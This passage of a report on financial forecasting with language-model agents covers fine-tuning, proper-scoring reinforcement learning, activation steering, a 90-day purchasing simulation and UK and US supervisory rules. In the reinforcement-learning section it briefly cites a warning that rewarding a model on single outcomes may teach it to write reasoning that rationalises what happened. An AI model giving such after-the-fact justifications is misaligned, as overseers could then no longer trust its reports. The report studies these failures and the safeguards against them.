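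### How far the correction reaches

Gao and colleagues say that LoRA preserves the model's general abilities because it leaves the original matrices frozen, but they did not test this. Merging BA into W changes the model's output on every prompt, not only those about forecasting. Zheng's experiment gives some reason for worry, because copies of GPT-4o mini trained on invented good or bad news later took different amounts of risk in an unrelated choice between a stock and a bond. A tester should run the same general exam and ordinary tasks before and after fine-tuning.

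It is also unknown whether the correction carries to new tasks. The test series had the same six values of ρ as the training series and the same wording. Gao and colleagues did not give the model that had trained on simulated series any stock returns, or the reverse, and they suggest uses in credit scoring and macroeconomic forecasting without trying them. Four cheap tests would show much of what is missing:

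- series with ρ at 0.5 or −0.5, which the model never saw in training
- a forecast five periods ahead
- the same numbers labelled as rainfall or sales
- the labelled list in reverse order, since a model that trained only on lists running from oldest to newest may have learned a rule about the last number printed

All of this evidence comes from one model with 32 billion parameters. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro had almost no error to correct in one-step forecasts of simulated series. Researchers outside the labs also cannot modify the parameters of such models directly.

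A simpler objection to fine-tuning for this purpose is that a regression on the same 2001–2011 returns would produce a forecast with very little computation, and anyone could read its weights. Fine-tuning is worthwhile only if the model has to combine past returns with something a regression can't use, such as news, and Gao and colleagues gave it only returns.

### Rewarding accurate forecasts

Reinforcement learning can train a model on the outcomes of events, without examples of correct forecasts. The model answers the same question several times, the developer scores each answer once the outcome is known, and training makes the better-than-average answers more likely. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) applied this method to a 14-billion-parameter model, with the negative Brier score as the reward. This score is "proper", meaning that a model gets the highest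 average reward by stating the probability its evidence supports. Rewarding only right answers would not penalise overconfidence.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, compared five proper rewards for training GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. They used 7,076 yes-or-no questions drawn from news events for training and 965 others for testing.

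| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error | Ranking of events (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier score | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Rule that stresses errors near 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

Forecasting 28.5% for every test question, the overall rate of "yes" answers, would have scored 0.204. Training roughly doubled the model's advantage over that forecast, from 0.018 to 0.039.

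Most of the visible change is in calibration, and some of that change may be specific to these questions. Only 27% of the training questions resolved "yes", and the trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the original. A model that mainly learned that newsworthy events usually don't happen would do worse on questions where "yes" is common. Turtel and colleagues note that the results may depend on the base rate. The gain in ranking is smaller, but a change in the base rate can't produce it.

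They also split the gains into bias, information and noise, where noise is scatter in the forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome. The logarithmic reward reduced noise most, and the Brier reward added the most information. An agent that acts on a single forecast benefits from less noise. A firm that averages ten forecasts already removes much of the noise, so it might prefer the model trained with the Brier reward. The comparison of all five rewards used only one training run each, but the logarithmic and Brier rewards showed the same contrast when repeated with three runs each.

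A detail of the training can create the very overconfidence it is meant to cure. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, studied a widely used method called GRPO, which subtracts the average reward of a group of answers and then divides by the group's standard deviation. Their mathematics can be followed with one event that has a true chance of 20%, and a model whose forecasts already cluster around 20%. If the event fails to happen, the forecasts all earn similar Brier rewards, and dividing by that small spread magnifies the differences. If it happens, the rewards differ about four times as much, and the division shrinks them. The failures end up counting four times too heavily relative to the successes:

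$$\frac{0.2/4}{0.2/4 + 0.8/1} \approx 0.06$$

Training then pushes a correct forecast of 20% towards 6%. Ye and colleagues show that with more than two outcomes, the distortion can also flatten the probabilities or move them between outcomes. In their experiments, the division made the probabilities worse but barely changed how often the top choice was correct, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. Turtel and colleagues left the division out for the same reason.

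Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, to search dated news, run code and forecast the same event on several dates before it was settled. The training events all came after the model's release, so it could not have memorised their outcomes. Its Brier score, where lower is better, improved from 0.731 to 0.626 on 230 later events and from 0.612 to 0.528 on a second benchmark. Giving every answer the same probability would have scored 0.771 and 0.680. These scores are higher than they would be for yes-or-no questions because the questions often had more than two possible answers.

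None of this work used return series, where the method would be harder to apply. Past returns predict the next month's return so weakly that the reward for any one forecast would be almost entirely luck. Simulated series avoid this problem because the developer knows the correct forecast and can reward closeness to it. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* warns that rewarding a model on a single outcome may teach it to write reasoning that rationalises what happened. It also recommends comparing this training with an external calibrator, which most studies do not do. A calibrator is a small formula that maps the model's stated probabilities onto observed frequencies. If events to which a model gives 80% happen 65% of the time, the calibrator replaces 80% with 65% without changing the model.

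### Steering the model's activity

As a model processes a prompt, each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to the activations while the model runs, without changing the parameters or the prompt. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models by Aligning Behavioral and Neural Representations* (2025) describes a simple way to find a direction by recording the activations for words associated with risk and for words associated with safety, then taking the average difference.

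Chen, Didisheim and colleagues used a more elaborate tool, a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites the activity as a much longer list, here of 131,072 features, nearly all of them zero at any moment. Many features correspond to a recognisable idea. The steering rule is

$$r' = r + \alpha d$$

where r is the activity, d is the direction of the chosen feature and α sets the strength. To reduce Gemma's optimism about news, they turned down a feature that responds to positive sentiment. They had 2.1 million overnight alerts from 2015 to 2024, and for each strength they built a portfolio that bought the companies with good labels and bet against those with bad ones.

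With steering, the share of good labels fell smoothly from 67.6% to 58.4%, whereas the prompt had cut it to almost nothing. The portfolio's Sharpe ratio, its return relative to its variability, rose from 4.24 to 4.51. Chen, Didisheim and colleagues conclude that steering reduced the optimism and kept the useful information. After steering, companies with good labels rose more (1.05% on the day, up from 0.95%), but those with bad labels fell less (0.67%, down from 0.94%), as happens when a threshold moves and borderline cases change sides. The 6% gain in the Sharpe ratio is modest, and a firm would have to choose the steering strength before seeing the returns. Gemma may also have memorized information from some of these years, though the researchers argue that this would affect every version equally.

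In the test with the two projects of equal risk, steering a risk-aversion feature never made the model pick the worse one. That is good evidence that steering can be more precise than a prompt, but steering still has side effects. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) reports that steering one behaviour shifts others systematically and very unevenly. The direction of each shift depends on the pair of behaviours, so a tester cannot assume that a harmless result for one feature holds for another.

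Another risk is that steering relies on hindsight. The same model had forecast rising Treasury bill rates during the 2008 crisis, when professionals forecast a fall. Chen, Didisheim and colleagues corrected this by strengthening a feature linked to quantitative easing, the central bank's bond-buying. They chose the feature after they knew where the error lay, which someone steering the model in 2008 would not have known.

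None of these studies steered extrapolation. Doing so would require finding a direction that separates, for example, the model's activity on lists where it repeats the latest value from its activity on lists where it forecasts a return to the average. It would also require access to the model's internals, which a firm that rents a model from OpenAI or Anthropic does not have.

### Letting other software compute the forecast

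An agent can also pass the numbers to a statistical program and use its forecast. Given 40 values of a simulated series, the program estimates ρ by least squares and multiplies the latest value by that estimate. If the true ρ is 0 and the latest value is 50, the program's forecast is typically off by about 8, compared with about 22 for people.

Researchers have divided forecasting between a language model and a time-series model in two main ways. In *LLM as Forecasting Planner* (2026), the language model plans how the text should influence the forecast, and the time-series model computes it. The paper also tested language models that write out the forecast directly. On monthly agricultural data, one such set-up had a mean squared error of about 470 when the model reasoned step by step first, and 1.3 when it did not. In *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026),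 the time-series model produces a baseline forecast, and an agent then adjusts it to the business situation, for instance to account for something the past numbers do not reflect.

The bias can return under either arrangement, because the model may choose how many past values to send, pick the method, or override the result. Liu's agents could run code but still often reported that worthless predictors would beat the historical average. An agent that adjusts a baseline could also add back a trend that the baseline had correctly ignored.

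A tester can measure this by logging both numbers, the program's forecast and the agent's final one, and fitting

$$F_{\text{final}} - F_{\text{program}} = c + d\,r_t + \text{noise}$$

where r_t is the latest return. If the prompt contains only past returns, the agent has no information that the program lacks, and d should be zero. A positive d means that the agent is extrapolating on top of the program's forecast. If the agent also reads news, some of its adjustments may be justified, and the tester then has to compare the errors of the two forecasts on later data. A language model's contribution can turn out to be worth nothing, as it did when a calibration rule gave zero weight to a model's market-risk scores.

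## Deciding what to delegate to a model agent

An agent that fails some of these tests may still be worth using, because the people who do the job now may do worse on them. GPT-4o's ranges for stock returns were too narrow, but less so than company executives' ranges for the market. So a firm that compared the model only with people would probably give it the job, and would overlook that ranges taken directly from past returns were more reliable than the model's and cost almost nothing.

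The firm should therefore test the agent on the same cases as the person or adviser it would replace and the simplest rule that could do the job. It should compare their results in money, after subtracting the cost of running and checking each one. Bias scores are a poor substitute for this comparison. An agent that puts too much weight on last month's return is expensive if it trades every month, but nearly harmless if its forecasts only break ties between similar funds.

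### Reading, advising and acting

The harm a bias does also depends on how directly the model's output affects financial decisions. A model may summarise documents for a person who then forecasts and decides, supply the forecast or advice itself, or place orders that nobody checks.

UK financial firms rarely give agents broad autonomy. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Of the 105 firms that answered detailed questions about agents, 80% used them to support decisions and 46% let them act within preset rules. At 22% of the firms, agents needed human approval for certain actions, and 2%, about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to have agents executing trades, making payments or approving customer outcomes within a year. The firms that answered may not be typical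 of the industry.

Delegating reading to a model agent is riskier than it looks, because a person can't weigh a fact that the summary left out. LeCompte (2026), in *Distortion/Bias in LLM Summaries of Text*, describes a paper by Grieser, Cookson and colleagues on two errors models make when processing text, omitting material and adding it. A summary that dropped a company's older quarters would give its reader a recency bias before any forecasting began. To check for this, a tester can list the ten most important facts in a document, shuffle the document's sections, and record which facts appear in the summary of each version.

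Scoring news as good or bad is also not purely mechanical, because the scores can depend on what the model was trained on. Zheng had his fine-tuned GPT models score 176,889 pieces of company news from −1 (bad) to 1 (good). The model trained on invented good financial news gave an average score of 0.49, and the one trained on bad news gave 0.11. Training on restaurant reviews also shifted the scores, to an average of 0.41 for favourable reviews and 0.18 for complaints. When a rating agency left Warner Bros. Discovery's credit rating unchanged, the model trained on favourable reviews scored the news as good and the one trained on complaints scored it as bad. The models disagreed most on the least clear-cut news, where an analyst would most want help.

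The tests on number series, returns and calibration apply directly when a model gives forecasts or advice. An agent that acts alone also needs a test of the whole job over many weeks, because its decisions change the evidence it sees later.

### Sixteen models against a fixed buying rule

Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, ran such a test in November 2026. They had 16 of the most capable current models buy fruit and vegetables for a simulated wholesaler over 90 days. Each morning the agent began a new conversation with only its saved notes, looked up sales records and suppliers' prices, and placed orders. It could also tell the software to cover any shortfall in a customer's order by buying locally, at about 2.5 times the wholesale price.

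Short-sighted buying does badly in the simulation for two reasons. First, sales records understate demand when a shelf is empty. If the shop sold 9 kg of a product on a day when the shelf was empty for 8 of 16 hours, demand was probably nearer 18 kg. An agent that forecast from the 9 kg would order too little, sell out and record low sales again. Second, restaurants react to short deliveries, but only after some weeks. In 12 of the 18 tasks, the wholesaler lost two-thirds of a customer's orders after three weeks of deliveries that were 10% short. In six of those 12, the cheapest supplier also became unreliable from day 21.

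The main comparison was with a fixed rule, which estimated demand from the past 14 days, adjusted for empty shelves, and bought enough from the cheapest supplier to cover the orders due, the delivery time and a day and a half of spare stock. Each model attempted every task three times, which gave 859 usable runs. The table shows average profit over 90 days for the rule and nine of the models. "Changed" covers the 12 tasks in which customers reacted.

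| Buyer | All tasks | Normal | Changed | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $7,749 | $10,145 | $6,551 | $213 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $7,703 | $9,346 | $6,881 | $134 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7,275 | $12,545 | $4,640 | $94 |
| Fixed rule | $6,412 | $10,051 | $4,592 | $0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,427 | $9,764 | $3,259 | $106 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $5,404 | $10,331 | $2,941 | $32 |
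| Gemini 4 Argon | $1,501 | $4,597 | −$46 | $70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $907 | $9,401 | −$3,340 | $23 |
| Grok 4.7 | −$4,722 | $5,711 | −$9,939 | $63 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −$8,667 | −$117 | −$12,942 | $2 |

Only three of the 16 models beat the rule, and the margins are small. Fable 5.2's advantage comes almost entirely from normal conditions, and it did no better than the rule when conditions changed. Astra and Carbon's advantage comes instead from changed conditions, where it is statistically significant, but only barely for Astra. The best of 16 models will also usually look a little better than they are.

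A scripted buyer that followed experienced wholesalers' practices earned $10,795, over $3,000 more than any model. For this job, a firm would gain more by writing down what its good buyers do than by renting the best model. However, the same team wrote the buyer's rules and built the simulator, so the rules may work better there than in a real warehouse.

### Knowing and not doing

The models' notes were often right, but the agents often didn't act on them. Bansal and colleagues examined nine models closely and found 136 cases where an agent wrote down a numerical demand forecast. In 107 of them, the agent then stocked less than 60% of its own forecast. Some caution makes sense with goods that rot, but all nine models bought less than the fixed rule, and runs that bought less earned less. After broccoli had been out of stock for seven days, GPT-6 Astra noted the problem and planned a modest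 increase, but broccoli was out of stock on nine of the next ten days.

Bansal and colleagues also checked whether acting on the notes would have improved the agents' results. They took 50 cases in which Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol had written that it should restock after a shortage. The agents had raised their orders in eight of them. When the researchers replayed the cases with the orders placed, the quarter's result rose by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales.

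Slow customer losses were harder still. In 323 quarters with customers who reacted, the agents linked falling orders to their own short deliveries in 69, and in 12 of those they protected all six customers within three days of writing this down. These counts somewhat understate the agents' performance, because an agent that protected every customer from the first morning had nothing to discover. That doesn't explain the results for Grok 4.7, which made the connection in 26 runs but didn't act on it promptly in any of them.

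Ouyang and Sui's simulated traders, by contrast, followed their forecasts fairly closely. The difference may arise because a buyer's note often had to influence orders on later mornings, though nobody has tested this.

Bansal and colleagues then tried to train Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, to avoid this fault. They restored the simulation to a morning late in a quarter that a stronger model had played, had Qwen finish the quarter four times, and rewarded the finishes that earned more than the original. On a business they had held back until the end, the trained model lost $4,495 a quarter and the untrained one lost $5,984. The difference of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so it could be due to chance. The change in behaviour was clearer, as the trained model withdrew protection from customers 1.0 times a quarter and the untrained one 5.8 times.

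Better instructions probably helped more than the training did. On the business used for development, rewriting the prompt took the untrained model from a loss of $8,599 to a profit of $1,216, partly because fewer runs broke down. The new prompt included rules the researchers had worked out from other businesses' records, such as protecting every customer from day one. Protecting customers consistently then exposed another weakness. On the held-back business, the trained model spent $11,868 per quarter on emergency purchases, compared with Astra's $4,190. About 90% of the trained model's emergency spending went on goods it could have bought wholesale on credit.

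### What advice does to the person who takes it

Most people who consult a model about money are asking for advice. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about money, including budgeting as well as investing. Since June, paying subscribers in the United States have been able to link their bank and investment accounts. ChatGPT can read the balances and transactions but cannot change anything. Zheng cites a 2026 TD Bank survey in which 55% of US consumers said they used AI to help manage their finances.

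Whether such advice reduces people's own biases seems to depend on the bias. In August 2025, the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research company, gave 3,793 adults in the UK and the US a series of short decisions. It randomly assigned them to work alone, with optional use of Gemini 2.5 Flash, with required use of it, or with required use of a version that encouraged reflection instead of giving answers. The figures below, from BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), compare people who worked alone with those who had to use the ordinary version.

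| Bias | What BIT measured | Alone | Had to consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Extra share who kept a worse meeting room after paying $300 for it instead of $30 | 29 points | 16 points |
| Outcome bias | Extra share who switched to a worse route after one unlucky trip | 32 points | 10 points |
| Anchoring | Rise in the median estimate of daily US births after seeing 50,000 instead of 100 | 24,000 | 2,000 |

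On the measure used earlier for opening offers, the random number's effect fell from about 0.48 to 0.04. But the number of births (about 9,900 a day) is a fact that a model can supply, so people may have copied a good answer without becoming less prone to anchoring. BIT also found that the groups did equally well on new sunk-cost and decoy problems once the model was taken away, which is consistent with this explanation.

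The decoy problem is a reason to be cautious about delegating choices to a model. BIT offered some people a choice between an online magazine subscription for $59 and a print and online bundle for $125. It offered others a third option, print alone for $125, which is worse than the bundle at the same price. The extra option had no effect on people working alone, but it pushed those who consulted the model towards the bundle. In BIT's own trials, the model could identify the decoy and still recommend the bundle.

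Dropout weakens all of these results. Among people working alone, 94% finished, compared with 70% of those who had to consult the model and 65% of those with the reflective version. Those who stayed may have been more patient or more willing to take advice.

None of the scenarios involved forecasting an investment. A model's advice could easily make such forecasts worse, since GPT-4o chased last week's winners more than people did. If many clients consult similar models, their mistakes will also tend to be the same, and asking a second model helps little when three models gave nearly the same opinion.

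### Safeguards

The other safeguards depend on the firm testing the exact model and prompt it will deploy on its own task. Published results can't replace this test, because small changes in wording can change a model's answers. CFA Institute's *Managing LLM Bias in Investing* (2026), a guide from the professional body for investment analysts, describes a test of nine OpenAI models, with 900 prompts for each, that presented identical financial information in positive or negative terms. The wording changed the models' evaluations most consistently for drawdowns (falls from a peak in value) and client retention.

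Testing costs are modest. At list prices, the 54 runs of GPT-6 Astra in the purchasing study cost about $11,500, and those of GPT-6.1 Sol about $1,700. The gap in profit between the best and worst of the 16 models was over $16,000 in one quarter. The more serious limitation is that a test covers only the situations its designer thought of.

An agent needs retesting after every model update. Claude Fable 5.1 earned less than the fixed rule and Fable 5.2 earned more, so a firm that had rightly rejected 5.1 would have been wrong to reject 5.2 on the same evidence. Prompt changes matter as much. Bansal and colleagues found that letting Qwen drop customer protection when it was "clearly uneconomic" turned an average profit of $1,216 into a loss of $4,473, though with only 12 runs per prompt. Firms seem to neglect retesting. In the UK survey, 94% had company-wide AI policies, but only about half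 reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews. A firm that rents its model also can't always choose when the version changes.

Position limits cap the loss from any kind of error, including kinds nobody has tested for. With a 5% limit, a share that loses half its value costs the portfolio 2.5%. The limits don't improve the agent's decisions, and a limit on each holding doesn't prevent concentration. An agent could have put 5% into each of twenty technology shares, most of which would have fallen together. The firm also needs a limit on groups of shares that move together, and another on the total across all its agents.

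With a fixed selling rule, the agent no longer makes the decision in which the disposition effect appears. The popular rule of selling anything that falls 10% below its purchase price is a bad choice because it brings the purchase price back into the decision, sells after falls that often partly reverse within a month, and makes every agent that bought at the same time sell at the same time. Better rules ignore the purchase price, such as selling when the expected return drops below that of cash, or returning to target weights on set dates. Someone has to review any fixed rule, because it can become outdated. The buying rule's profit more than halved when conditions changed.

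A separate statistical forecast removes most of the agent's opportunity to extrapolate, but it misses anything outside its data, such as an announcement made that morning. The results for the purchasing agents also show that an agent may not use a good forecast when it decides how much to order. It is safer to have ordinary software calculate the order size from the forecast and let the agent propose exceptions, each with a reason that the firm logs and later scores.

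Human approval is the safeguard that people trust most, but the evidence for it is weaker than it seems. CFA Institute reports that a "human-in-the-loop" method reduced framing bias more than anything else tried, while defining the bias in the prompt did little. The people in that method rewrote the prompts to include both the positive and the negative view. They did not approve or reject the model's answers, so we can infer little from the result about whether an approver would catch a bad trade. BIT's participants adopted the model's bad answer as well as its good ones. An approver who reads a fluent case for buying last month's winners may well agree with it, since people chase trends too.

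Human approval should be a better check on the agent if the approver writes down their own decision before seeing the agent's. The firm can also insert a few plainly wrong orders and count how many the approver accepts. CFA Institute advises setting thresholds and reserving human review for decisions that are consequential or hard to reverse, which is sensible because nobody can carefully review hundreds of trades a day.

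### What supervisors require

UK and US supervisors apply their existing rules to agents. The FCA says it does not plan extra regulations for AI and prefers flexibility to prescriptive rules. It leaves much of the choice of tests to firms, and its *AI in financial services* (2026) gives examples of good and poor practice to help them.

The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, covers financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports its main points. A firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance, whether they built the AI system or bought it. They must be able to show that they understand how much autonomy it has, what risks it creates, and how those risks will be controlled, including under stress. A technology company whose product gives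 financial advice or arranges credit may need authorisation, whatever it calls itself.

The FCA's Consumer Duty, which requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to customers, is the existing rule that applies most directly to biased advice. A firm that has measured its model's trend-chasing and deploys the model uncorrected would struggle to argue that the resulting losses were unforeseeable. This could tempt firms not to test, but their duty to understand the system's risks mostly rules out ignorance as a defense.

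The FCA's Mills Review, published in July 2026, judged the current framework a strong foundation. According to the law firm Freshfields (2026), the review also expected the Consumer Duty and the rules on senior managers to come under growing pressure as systems begin to act for people. Another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, reports the review's view that consumers must be able to give agents authority that is limited, verifiable and revocable.

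FINRA, which oversees brokerage firms in the United States, included a section on generative AI in its 2026 oversight report. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) notes that this was the first edition to discuss the risks of agents. DLA Piper's *FINRA flags generative AI risks and governance expectations* (2025) explains that FINRA expects firms to adapt their written supervisory procedures to the technology they use. FINRA's guidance on agents is softer, and the consultancy iason summarises it as advice to consider restricting an agent's access, tracking its actions and setting guardrails. FINRA also encourages firms to monitor prompts, outputs and model versions, and a firm that keeps those records has most of what it needs for a retest.

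Hong Kong may soon go further. *SFC to issue new guidance for agentic AI on rising tech adoption* (Srinivasan, 2026) reports that the city's securities regulator is preparing principles-based guidance for AI agents that keeps people accountable throughout.
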